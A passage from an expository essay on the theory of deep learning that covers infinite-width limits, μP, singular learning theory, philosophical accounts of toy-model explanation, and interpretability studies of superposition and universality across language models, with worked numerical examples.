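Given the structure of the input data, kernel theorists can accurately predict a linearized network's average test error on any target function and trace its preference for some functions over others to its architecture. Simon and colleagues also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means training an already trained model a little further, happens close to the linearized regime. It may therefore be reasonable to describe a fine-tuning run with a kernel, provided measurements of the activations confirm that the run is close to that regime.

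The theory mispredicts how much data a network needs. Suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them, chosen from 161,700 possible sets of three. Apart from its starting output, a lazy network trained on 1,000 examples can only produce weighted sums of 1,000 functions, K(x, x₁) to K(x, x₁₀₀₀), which depend on the training inputs but not on the answers. Because the 161,700 possible products are uncorrelated with one another, 1,000 fixed functions can account for at most 1,000/161,700 of a product's variance, or about 0.6%, averaged over all the products. For products of ten numbers, there are about 17 trillion possibilities, so this limit is far lower.

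This bound doesn't apply to a network that learns features, because its hidden neurons can adapt to the answers. Such a network may still learn slowly, and long products are hard for gradient descent too. The contrast is clearest for "ladder" functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where finding each term helps with the next. *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren's introduction to the feature-learning limit, says that ordinary training can learn such functions, while kernel methods need exponentially many examples. Kernel methods do well enough on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), they only memorize the examples, at least in the regimes that theorists have studied.

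The most useful prediction in this area comes from the feature-learning limit and concerns hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. In an ordinary transformer, the best learning rate falls as width grows, so a value tuned on a small model is too high for a large one. Greg Yang and collaborators worked out how the learning rate and initial weights should scale with width so that every layer keeps learning features, a method called the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP. When they trained transformers of different widths on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate under μP stayed nearly constant. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and use the same settings on a large one.

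This is a good example of a check within a family of models, but it leaves much open. The theory implies that the best learning rate eventually settles as width grows, but it doesn't establish how soon, and the width of real models is far smaller than the size of their datasets. Simon and colleagues say that the theory doesn't fully explain how well the method works. Later studies suggest that a few statistics of the weight matrices settle quickly and approximately determine the best settings.

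The most detailed success of the feature-learning limit is on modular addition. As Dmitry and Lauren recount, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived the statistical distribution of every neuron's weights in a two-layer network that learns the task, and predicted what fraction of the data the network needs to generalize rather than memorize. Their results closely matched experiments at large but realistic widths. However, the derivation assumes Bayesian learning, an idealized procedure that weighs all possible parameter settings instead of following a gradient to one of them. Dmitry and Lauren also expect the approach to work less well for mechanisms that depend strongly on depth.

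Researchers tested one of the infinite-width model's central assumptions directly. In the feature-learning limit, each neuron responds only to the combined effect of all the others, and that effect is the sum of the neurons. They trained a wide two-layer network on a task with two inputs, froze it, and then trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each in isolation from the rest. Together, the new neurons had the same distribution of weights as the original network and a very similar loss. When they repeated this with a frozen network closer to the lazy limit, the new neurons didn't match it. This test is more informative than comparing outputs, but a two-layer network with two inputs is about the easiest case.

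Dmitry and Lauren say it doesn't make sense to ask which regime real models belong to. The theorems that sort networks into two regimes apply only when the width is enormous compared with the amount of data, and no real model is that wide. Particular phenomena do carry over from one limit or the other to finite networks. Anyone relying on either limit should justify it separately for each phenomenon, since a limit's success on handwritten digits is weak evidence that it will work for arithmetic.

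### Adding finite width back

Roberts and Yaida's *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* adds finite-width corrections to the lazy limit. The size of these corrections depends on the ratio of depth to width. The reason depth matters is easiest to see in a network without activation functions.

Take L layers of width n, with random weights of variance 1/n, and feed in an input whose squared length is 1. The average squared length stays at 1 in every layer. In an infinitely wide network of fixed depth, the squared length is exactly 1 every time. In a finite one, each layer multiplies it by a random factor with average 1 and variance 2/n, and these factors compound. After L layers the variance is

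(1 + 2/n)^L − 1 ≈ 2L/n

| Width n | Depth L | Depth/width | Exact variance | First correction, 2L/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0202 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.219 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.221 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 6.37 | 2 |

The two middle rows differ tenfold in width but agree closely because the ratio is the same. In the last row, the first correction is far too small. The average there is still exactly 1, but this is misleading because about half of such networks shrink the squared length to less than 0.37, while a few very large values keep the average at 1. Roberts and Yaida's expansion is reliable when the depth is much smaller than the width, but not when the two are comparable.

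By this measure, infinite-width models should approximate large language models well. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its depth-to-width ratio is about 0.008. But this ratio is the natural measure for networks without residual connections, and transformers have these shortcuts, which add a layer's input to its output. A small ratio is also better evidence about the network at the start of training than about how training changes it.

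In the lazy limit the kernel never changes, and finite width lets it change a little, so the corrections reintroduce feature learning as a small effect. The solvable example shows this happening. With 1/√N scaling, the kernel ends up larger by a factor of √(1 + 1/N), which is about 1 + 1/(2N). With a general multiplier α, the factor is

√(1 + 1/α²) = 1 + 1/(2α²) − 1/(8α⁴) + …

For α = 30, the first correction gives 1.00056, which is correct to five decimal places. For α = 0.1, the true factor is 10.05, but the first correction gives 51, and adding the next gives −1,199. As with tanh at x = 2, adding terms increases the error, because the network has moved too far from its starting point.

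Dmitry and Lauren argue more generally that correction terms improve the lazy limit where it already performs well, but don't remove its need for exponentially many examples on functions such as the ladders. Finite-width corrections can therefore justify the lazy description of a network whose weights barely changed during training, but a researcher studying a network that learned features has to start from the feature-learning limit.

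### Letting the data grow instead

Theorists can also hold the network fixed and let the number of training examples, n, go to infinity. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, does this for Bayesian learning. It compares regions of parameter space, each corresponding to a different solution, by a quantity called the free energy:

F(n) ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the loss per example at the best parameters in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the region shrinks as the data require a closer fit. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. If the free energies of two regions differ by 10, the region with the lower value is e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable.

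The second term comes from the volume of plausible parameter settings. With n examples, a setting stays plausible if its loss per example is within about 1/n of the lowest. The volume of settings within ε of the lowest loss shrinks like ε^λ, so the plausible volume shrinks like n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n. If the loss near its minimum is θ², staying within ε means keeping |θ| below √ε, so λ = ½. If it is θ⁴, the loss is flatter and λ = ¼. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Neural networks usually have a smaller λ because many parameter settings compute the same function. The network with two weights a and b fits its one example anywhere on the curve ab = s, so its λ is ½ instead of the 1 that d/2 gives.

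Suppose a network has two available solutions. The simple one has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 5, and the detailed one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50.

| Examples n | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, detailed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 145 | 445 |
| 10,000 | 1,146 | 1,461 |
| 100,000 | 11,058 | 10,576 |

Below about 48,600 examples, the simple solution is favored over the better-fitting one because it occupies much more of parameter space. The preference switches around that point, so a small increase in data can replace one solution with a very different one.

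The formula omits terms that grow more slowly than log n, including constants. People who otherwise like the theory disagree about whether these terms are small in practice. If a constant favored the detailed solution by 200, the switch would happen at about 25,700 examples instead of 48,600. Every parameter in a network can contribute to its constant, while log n is only about 18 for a hundred million examples. The omitted terms may therefore become negligible only with more examples than anyone will ever have.

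*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts Watanabe's theorem but argues that it reveals little about realistic networks. In a model with many parameters, guaranteeing the theorem's prediction can take exponentially many examples. The flat valleys also have to be exactly flat, and a slight imperfection in the data or the architecture destroys them.

Suppose a one-parameter model has the loss θ⁴ + 0.01θ², where the second term is a small imperfection. Very close to zero that term dominates, so the theorem gives λ = ½ for infinite data. With 100 examples, plausible values of θ extend to about 0.3, where θ⁴ is roughly ten times the other term, and the model behaves as if λ were ¼. The change comes at around 10,000 examples, and below that the right exponent comes from θ⁴ alone, not from applying the theorem to the full loss. The singular description can therefore still be useful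 despite an imperfection, but someone has to find the range in which it holds.

In the post's more damaging case, no such range seems to exist. A two-layer network without activation functions learns a matrix as a product of two smaller ones. The matrix's singular values are the strengths of its independent components. The theory works if some are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, however, most singular values of a weight matrix roughly follow a power law, i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 1,000th value is still 6% of the first, and the 1,001st is only 0.04% smaller than the 1,000th, so there is no gap after which the rest can be treated as zero. The post compares the theory with an exact formula for this network and reports that the theory gets even the power law for the free energy wrong. This is the right sort of test, although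 the post leaves out most of the calculation. The post's other case is modular addition, where the leading part of the free energy comes from a roughly fixed amount of freedom per neuron and not from any flat valley.

In the comments under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a LessWrong post, one commenter defends the theory by pointing out that physicists and statisticians use expansions like this all the time. With any such expansion, nobody can rule out in advance that the omitted terms are larger than the leading ones, so experiments have to decide. The commenter adds that Watanabe's textbooks contain many examples where the effects show up at moderate n. Another commenter, who disagrees, guesses that networks, especially very wide ones, usually start generalizing correctly before the theory's leading terms become dominant. This commenter also thinks that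 solvable cases could settle the matter as well as experiments, and admits that the argument so far isn't conclusive.

The defender is right that the formula may be used at moderate n, but the person using it has to show that it works there, for instance by estimating λ at several dataset sizes and checking that the estimates level off. According to the critical post, they do not level off in the regimes of interest, even approximately, but they are still worth having. In networks that learn modular addition, the estimated λ tracks the description length of the learned algorithm, and so distinguishes memorizing from generalizing. A researcher can report that as a measurement without claiming that flat valleys explain it.

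Even a perfect expansion would describe Bayesian learning, but real networks learn by gradient descent. The defender expects the two to turn out closer than they now appear, but says this hasn't been shown yet.

### Learning mechanics and its reception

Simon and colleagues want to turn results like these into a science, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with statistical and quantum mechanics. They expect it to emerge from solvable models, limits, empirical laws, the theory of hyperparameters, and behavior that very different networks share. They want its claims to be derived from the training process and tested by experiment. They also want it to be "humble", meaning that each result should be taught along with its boundaries. In their analogy, learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, the study of circuits inside trained networks is its biology, and the study of a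 model's personality and goals is its psychology.

Much of Simon and colleagues' program depends on the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. A wider and deeper network would come closer to an ideal continuous one, much as a weather simulation has a smaller error when it divides the air into a finer grid. Finite size would then save money but usually reduce performance. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it, and that a general benefit of finite size that can't be had any other way would refute it.

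If true, the hypothesis would justify using infinite-width models in general, but whether it is true depends on the choice of limit. It is false as stated for the lazy limit, because small finite networks have outperformed their own tangent kernels. A defender therefore has to apply it to a limit in which features still change, and show that real networks are close enough to that limit.

The program met a skeptical but friendly reception on LessWrong. *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues' April 2026 paper, finds the case for some theory of deep learning stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. The reviewer says the field has so far mostly explained phenomena that people already knew about. The main exception is μP, whose rules engineers could have found by trial and error or from a simple toy model. The reviewer also reports, after talking to engineers, that these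 theories had not helped them with language models. Most importantly, learning mechanics isn't meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network.

Simon and colleagues would accept part of this. They assign individual mechanisms to the "biology" and hope only to give that work firmer foundations. A commenter drew a different lesson, arguing that if good theories of learning explain so little about the best language models, the field probably lacks a theory of data. The reviewer was unconvinced and replied that a well-known 2016 result had already shown that the data matter. Networks can fit completely random labels, from which there is nothing to generalize, so no theory can explain generalization by the network and its training alone.

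Three days later the reviewer published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. The reviewer had associated infinite width mainly with the lazy limit and had credited μP to Greg Yang's individual brilliance. On rereading the literature, the reviewer found that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain, which tracked how signals pass layer by layer through very wide random networks. μP therefore came from a research tradition whose predictions had built on one another and held up in practice. The reviewer now recommends this work to mathematically minded newcomers.

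The reviewer changed their mind only partly, and still considers it far from established that any theory will explain why gradient descent generalizes, why particular architectures work, or which features a network will learn. A commenter doubted that μP could lead to anything relevant to safety. The reviewer agreed that it probably doesn't on its own, except insofar as it discourages people from using the lazy limit as their picture of a neural network.

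## Judging when a toy model stands for a whole class of networks

A finite network differs from an infinitely wide one only in its width, so researchers can increase the width step by step and watch the gap between them close. They cannot get from the two-weight network to a language model this way, because restoring everything the toy model leaves out would reproduce the system that was too complicated to understand. Anyone who uses a toy model to explain large networks must therefore argue that what it leaves out makes no difference to the behavior in question.

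### How a grid of particles can explain the flow of water

Many philosophers hold that a model explains because it accurately represents the features of its target that matter. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, call these "common features" accounts and argue that they fail for some toy models. In their view, a toy model can explain a pattern shared by very different systems, even if it caricatures them all. The explanation comes from showing why the details that distinguish those systems are irrelevant to the pattern.

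Their main example is the hexagonal-grid model of fluids that Rice also used. When physicists average over many of its particles and steps, the flow through a simulated pipe has the same parabolic profile as a slow, steady flow of real liquid, fastest in the middle and still at the walls.

The grid shares three features with ordinary fluids. Each particle affects only its neighbors, collisions conserve the number of particles and their total momentum, and the flow has no preferred direction. Batterman and Rice ask why these features are necessary for the behavior, why other details are irrelevant, and why such different fluids share them. They answer with renormalization, which repeatedly averages away a system's fine detail. Systems that end up with the same large-scale description form a universality class. The grid can stand in for water because both belong to the same class.

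The requirement that the flow have no preferred direction rules out some models whose collisions are local and conserve particles and momentum. An earlier model, from the 1970s, met those other conditions but used a square grid, and its whirlpools came out square. The square shape comes from how a moving fluid carries its own momentum, which on a grid depends on the sum of cos⁴φ over all the directions in which particles can move, where φ is the angle between each direction and the flow. For the four directions of a square grid, the sum is 2 when the fluid flows along the grid lines and 1 when it flows diagonally. For the six directions of a hexagonal grid, it is 2.25 whichever way the fluid flows.

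The large-scale flow therefore depends on the grid's shape, but not on whether there is a grid at all. Both grids look equally unlike water, so nobody could have chosen between them by resemblance. This strongly supports Batterman and Rice's view that resemblance isn't what makes the model work.

Another example from physics shows how precise, and how limited, such an argument can be. Below a certain critical temperature, a fluid's liquid and gas have different densities. *Idealizations and Analogies* (Rodriguez, 2021) describes how, near that temperature, the difference in density shrinks in proportion to the remaining temperature gap raised to the power 0.33, so each halving of the gap reduces the difference by about 20%. The magnetization of some magnets and the ordering of atoms in alloys of two elements follow the same law with the same exponent. If all forces are short-range, the exponent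 depends essentially only on the number of spatial dimensions and the number of components in the quantity that vanishes.

The Ising model, a lattice of arrows that can only point up or down, matches fluids, magnets and alloys in both respects. Physicists can therefore use it to calculate the exponent for all three, although it describes each of them poorly. But they can't use it to calculate a fluid's critical temperature, because that differs across the class. It is 17 °C for xenon and −229 °C for neon.

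### Whether shared features still do the explaining

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objected that Batterman and Rice's account may reduce to the kind they reject, which explains by common features. If water and the grid behave alike because averaging leads both to the same large-scale description, then they have in common the feature of leading to that description. Lange also argued that belonging to the same class is symmetric. If it allows the grid to explain water, it should also allow water to explain the grid, but scientists don't explain toy models that way. Finally, Lange denied that an explanation has to answer all of Batterman and Rice's questions. A physicist can explain a flow by a symmetry without explaining why the symmetry holds.

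*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defense of Batterman and Rice, replies that Lange misidentifies what they want to explain, which is a pattern across many systems. They explain it by demonstrating that the details are irrelevant. On this view, the grid is just another member of the class, so nobody has to say why it explains water and not the reverse. The paper's reply to the charge of collapse is weaker. It grants that membership of the class may count as a common feature, but says that citing it explains little without an account of how the averaging picks out the relevant details. Lange could accept that and still maintain that it is the relevant features that explain the pattern, once physicists have found them.

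In *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2016), Povich independently made some of the same objections and added that renormalization shows that details are irrelevant without showing why. Povich compares this to knowing that the cerebellum seems to be irrelevant to consciousness, even though it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, without knowing the reason. Renormalization also doesn't explain why some substances have the three features and others lack them. Physicists had to study liquid crystals to find out that their often rod-shaped molecules give them a preferred direction, and that describing them requires adding terms to the usual flow equations.

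Lange and Povich give the more natural explanation of why a particular fluid flows as it does, which is that it has the three features. But Batterman and Rice are right that the user of a toy model has to state which features it shares with its target and also give evidence that the remaining differences don't matter. The square grid, for example, shares locality and conservation with water, but a researcher who listed only those two features would still have a bad model, and couldn't tell from the list that something was missing.

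For neural networks, most of that evidence has to come from experiments. A similar difficulty affects Batterman and Rice's other example, Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. When one sex is rarer, its members have better mating prospects, so parents who tend to produce that sex have more grandchildren and the tendency spreads. The explanation covers sheep and mule deer despite their differences because sons and daughters take about the same resources to raise, which isn't true of bees. But renormalization was designed for physical systems, and Povich notes that Batterman and Rice don't say which method would replace it for animal populations. Deep learning theorists don't have an accepted replacement either, but they can change one detail of a network, retrain it and check whether the behavior persists.

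### What carries over from a linear network

The deep linear network is a good place to try this because theorists can calculate the result of each change. Take two layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, with inputs that are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and let Σ be the matrix of correlations between the right answers and the inputs. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights follow

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

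τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

where t counts training steps and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Any matrix Σ is a sum of separate components, or modes, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of answers with some strength s. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, as in the solution by Saxe and colleagues, each mode has its own weight b in the first layer and c in the second, and the modes don't interfere with one another:

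τ db/dt = c(s − bc)

τ dc/dt = b(s − bc)

Write a for the product bc, which is how much of the mode the network has learned. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (b² + c²)(s − a). If b and c start equal they stay equal, so b² + c² is 2a and each mode follows the equation of the network with two weights:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Starting from a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

and the network has learned half the mode at time

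t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at about 0.75τ and a mode of strength 1 at about 2.3τ. At a learning rate of 0.01, these times are about 75 and 230 steps.

Suppose the network has two inputs and must learn two outputs, 2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ and 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂. The strong mode, with s = 4, is what the outputs have in common, and the weak mode, with s = 1, is how they differ. At 1.2τ the network's outputs are about 2.0x₁ + 1.9x₂ and 1.9x₁ + 2.0x₂. It has learned the common part almost completely, but its two outputs are nearly the same. The coefficients of 1.9 have overshot their target of 1.5 and come back down only when the network learns the difference.

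We can vary the toy model to see which of its results still hold. With L layers, each mode depends on a product of L weights, and the same steps give τ da/dt = L a^(2−2/L)(s − a).

| Layers | Starting value a₀ | Strength 4 half learned | Strength 1 half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.69τ | 0.68τ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.75τ | 2.30τ |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1.32τ | 4.61τ |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.03τ | 3.77τ |

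The times change in every row, but every network with more than one layer still learns the strong mode first. A single layer learns both modes at practically the same time. The order is also robust to unequal starting values. With two layers, the strong mode would have to start about 240,000 times smaller than the weak one for both to be half learned at the same time. Large starting weights make the order less pronounced. The linear networks that learn the strong mode first therefore form a fairly well-defined class, with at least two layers and small starting weights of roughly similar size.

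Nonlinear networks often learn in a similar order. Simon and colleagues list several changes that strengthen the tendency to learn a few components at a time, including smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier training batches and a penalty on large weights. The effects of starting size and depth fit the table, which is some evidence that the toy model captures a real cause.

Neither the formula for the learning times nor the list of modes carries over to nonlinear networks. Suppose two inputs are each 1 or −1 at random and the right answer is their product. The answer is uncorrelated with either input, so every mode has strength zero and a linear network learns nothing, though a nonlinear network can learn the product. To say that the nonlinear network learns "strong" or "simple" parts first, a researcher has to define strength or simplicity in some other way, because the input-output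 correlations in Σ don't describe the whole task.

### Evidence from language models

To predict how a change in the training data would affect a large model, developers usually try the change on small ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry tested this practice in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025). They trained language models of several sizes, from 40 million to 760 million parameters, on each of ten training sets. Six of the sets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and four were assembled by automatic selection methods. The researchers then measured each model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the training data that gave small models a low loss also did so for the largest ones.

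The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of the 760-million-parameter models, although the small ones took 175 times less computation to train. This was true even on HellaSwag and COPA, two multiple-choice tests where some small models did no better than guessing. This can happen because accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first. If better data raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 60%, the model still gets the question wrong, but its loss on the right answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61.

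The smallest models, which used 370 times less computation than the largest, were poor guides on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two test sets that ask factual questions, but good guides on the other four. How small a model can be also depends on what developers use it for. When Khaddaj and colleagues used small language models to choose training data for a large one, the benefit began to fall once the small model's computation dropped to a quarter of the large one's. But for tracing an image classifier's outputs to its training examples, networks 1,000 times smaller did nearly as well as the full-sized one, though neither did very well. They scored 0.19 and 0.21 respectively, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

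Each correlation between models is calculated from only ten training sets, some of them very different from one another. A small model's results may separate good sources from bad ones without showing which of two similar mixtures is better. The largest model in the experiment also has only 760 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 3,700 times as many. It is reasonable to guess that the conclusion holds at that size, but the experiment did not test it.

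Comparing the insides of networks is harder because researchers first have to decide what counts as the same part. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways in which parts of two networks might correspond. They might have the same function, emerge at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other parts in the same way, or lie in similar regions of weight space. A match in one respect doesn't guarantee a match in the others.

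Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in 36 models from Pythia, a family built for studying training. The models came in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine runs of each size from different random starting weights. Strong heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous token. The positions of these heads varied much more, especially between sizes. Larger models also developed them earlier and more strongly.

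A researcher who finds such a head in one Pythia model can therefore expect to find one in another and can estimate when it appeared, but will have to search for it. All 36 models were trained on the same data, so the consistency may not extend to models trained on other data. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what they contribute to the output.

Models can also do the same task in different ways. One such task is completing the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2, an older family of models from OpenAI, use the same circuit for this task, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses this known difference to test a way of comparing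 mechanisms without describing them first.

They made variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They then tested whether each variant's activations were more like those of its original or those of the other model. A score of 0 means variants always resemble their own original more, and a score of 1 means the two models are indistinguishable by this comparison. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

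Sun and Toneva also tried the method on networks whose mechanisms they had chosen themselves. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They generated 100 networks from each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. The average score between sorting and counting networks was only 0.01, compared with 0.43 among the four kinds of sorting network. Equal accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

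The high scores within families suggest that someone could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to learn the general method the 2.8-billion-parameter model uses to complete the sentence about John and Mary. The scores don't identify the larger model's components, because the earlier work on Pythia found that larger models use more components for the same method. A few Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2, and Sun and Toneva can't yet explain why.

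Some researchers expect such differences to shrink as models grow. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that models' representations become more alike as the models get larger and train on more data. Trott reasons that their mechanisms may then become more alike too. Results from one task in two families of fairly small models can't refute that, but they show that the convergence isn't complete at 2.8 billion parameters.

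The experiments suggest that universality supports claims about a named observable across the class of networks in which someone has tested it. Two such claims are that data that lower the loss of a 57-million-parameter model usually lower the loss of a 760-million-parameter one, and that Pythia models develop previous-token heads after about 2 billion tokens. We can't infer from either claim which head performs a given function in a particular network, just as we can't infer the critical temperature of xenon from the exponent 0.33. Those details have to be measured in the network itself.

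### Superposition, a toy result that became a tool

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a small network to explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated things. They proposed that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in the space of activations, which they called superposition. Their toy network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of biases and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

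In the smallest case, a network must represent two features with one stored number. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could store only the first feature and always output p for the second, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). Or it could store both as h = x₁ − x₂ and read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This is exact unless both features are present, when they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both, so the average squared error is 2p².

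| Probability p of each feature | Error storing one feature | Error storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Storing both is better whenever p is below one third, and much better when features are rare. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained behaved similarly. They kept only the most important features when features were usually active. When features were rare, they stored more of them than they had dimensions, sometimes in regular shapes, such as a pentagon of five features in two dimensions.

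If a language model's activations are also sums of a few active features from a very large set, a sparse autoencoder should be able to recover those features. Within about a year of the toy model, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had tried this on small language models and found many dictionary entries that people could interpret. The next year, OpenAI built its large dictionary for GPT-4.

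The toy model showed that rare features are enough to make superposition worthwhile in a network of that design. It didn't show that the differences between that network and a language model are unimportant, and some look important. Elhage and colleagues chose the features in advance and made each one a single number, so they could check whether the network had stored it. Nobody has such a list for a language model, or knows whether all of its activations divide into features of this kind. The dictionary trained on GPT-4's activations reconstructed them imperfectly. It may have been too small, or part of what it missed may not consist of sparse features. Studying the toy model can't show which explanation is right, because its activations consist of sparse features by construction.

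Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with noon at the top and midnight at the bottom. A dictionary limited to one active entry at a time has to cover the circle with separate directions. With 12 evenly spaced entries, each stands for a two-hour period, and the reconstruction is off by at most 26% of the circle's radius. With 24 entries, each stands for one hour, and the largest error is 13%. A person could easily interpret the entries in both dictionaries, but the researcher chose how many there were, and the network doesn't have 12 or 24 separate features. Two training runs can also give different entries, even with the same activations and dictionary size.

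Superposition in the toy model is a good reason to look for sparse features in a language model. But before relying on a particular feature found there, a researcher has to change the activation along its direction in that language model and check whether the output changes as the feature's interpretation predicts.

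## Setting a cutoff and bounding what is left out

A researcher who covers a circle of times with 12 dictionary entries has decided to ignore differences of less than about two hours. Every proxy for a trained network involves a decision like this, though the researcher may see it only as a software setting, such as the size of a dictionary or the number of directions to keep. Physicists have faced the same decision for almost a century, and they handle it by building effective theories. An effective theory holds only within a stated range of scales and comes with an estimate of its error there. Its cutoff is the level of detail beyond which it does not apply.

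### Fermi's theory of weak decay

A muon is a heavy relative of the electron. It lasts about two millionths of a second and then turns into an electron and two neutrinos. In 1933 Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of radioactive decay in which four particles meet at a single point, and physicists later applied it to the muon. They now know that the decay has an extra step, in which the muon emits a W boson, a particle about 760 times as heavy as the muon, which almost immediately turns into the electron and one of the neutrinos.

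With the W boson included, the strength of the interaction depends on the energy E that passes through it. The strength is proportional to 1/(M² − E²), where M is the W boson's mass, about 80.4 GeV (one GeV is roughly the energy in a proton's mass). *Hadronic and radiative decays of the tau lepton* (2013) gives the expansion that connects this expression to Fermi's theory:

1/(M² − E²) = (1/M²)(1 + E²/M² + E⁴/M⁴ + …)

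Fermi's theory keeps only the first term, which is a constant. Its relative error is exactly (E/M)², and adding the next term changes the error to (E/M)⁴.

| Energy E | Error of Fermi's theory | Error after adding the next term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.106 GeV (muon decay) | 0.0002% | Under a billionth of 1% |
| 1.78 GeV (decay of the tau, a heavier relative) | 0.05% | 0.00002% |
| 40 GeV | 25% | 6% |
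| 80 GeV | 99% | 98% |
| 100 GeV | 155% | 239% |

In muon decay, E can't exceed the muon's mass, so the error is less than two parts in a million. Near 80 GeV, collisions have enough energy to produce real W bosons and the theory fails. The formula also ignores the W boson's short lifetime, which matters close to its mass. Above 80 GeV, adding terms makes the answer worse, as it did for tanh at x = 2.

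Fermi couldn't have calculated the constant from the properties of the W boson, which was unknown at the time. Physicists determine it by measuring the muon's lifetime, and this one constant accounts for nearly everything about the W boson that matters at low energy. According to *Complete Two Loop Electroweak Contributions to the Muon Lifetime*, physicists still use Fermi's theory for muon decay because it is the appropriate theory at that energy, not for historical reasons.

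Fermi's equations can't be used on their own to find where they stop working. At very high energies they give probabilities greater than one, and a physicist who knew nothing of the W boson might have taken the energy where this starts as the theory's limit. *Resurrecting the Standard Model Effective Field Theory interferences at colliders* (2025) points out that the real limit, the W boson's mass, is much lower. Between those two energies, the theory gives wrong answers that look sensible.

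Manohar (2018), in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories*, distinguishes effective theories from ordinary models by whether physicists can systematically reduce the error. An effective theory has a small ratio δ, such as the energy divided by the W boson's mass. A calculation carried to order n has an error of about δ to the power n + 1, so physicists know how far to carry it to reach a smaller error. A simple quark model describes particles such as the proton to within about 25%, but it isn't the first term of any expansion, and physicists can't improve it step by step.

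By this standard, the replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built is an ordinary model rather than an effective theory. Its 50% agreement with the original was measured, and no expansion predicts how much that figure would rise with a dictionary twice as large. Roberts and Yaida's expansion, which gives corrections in the ratio of depth to width, is much closer to an effective theory.

Whether an effect is negligible also depends on the observable. In Manohar's example, the weak force shifts the energy levels of hydrogen so little that physicists can ignore it unless they need an accuracy of about one part in 10¹⁴. But the same force is the leading cause of a slight difference between atoms and their mirror images, so physicists can't ignore it when calculating that difference.

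King (2025), in *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories*, argues that an effective theory can replace a fuller one in explaining a particular phenomenon only if it still yields the phenomenon and the fuller theory justifies each omission. The warrant therefore comes from the fuller theory and covers only that phenomenon below the cutoff. If nobody knows the fuller theory, or if it doesn't explain the phenomenon either, the effective theory's explanation needs some other support.

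A neural network is unusual on this account because the fuller theory is the network itself. A researcher can therefore check every omission by running the network, which Fermi could not do with W bosons. But if Lillicrap and Kording are right that a complete list of weights isn't an explanation, a simplified description can get its accuracy from the network without getting an explanation from it.

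### Coarse-grain, rescale, repeat

Fermi's theory leaves out one heavy particle. A magnet or a turbulent fluid has detail at every size, so physicists remove the detail in stages. This is the renormalization that Batterman and Rice relied on, and a long list of independent random numbers is enough to show its steps.

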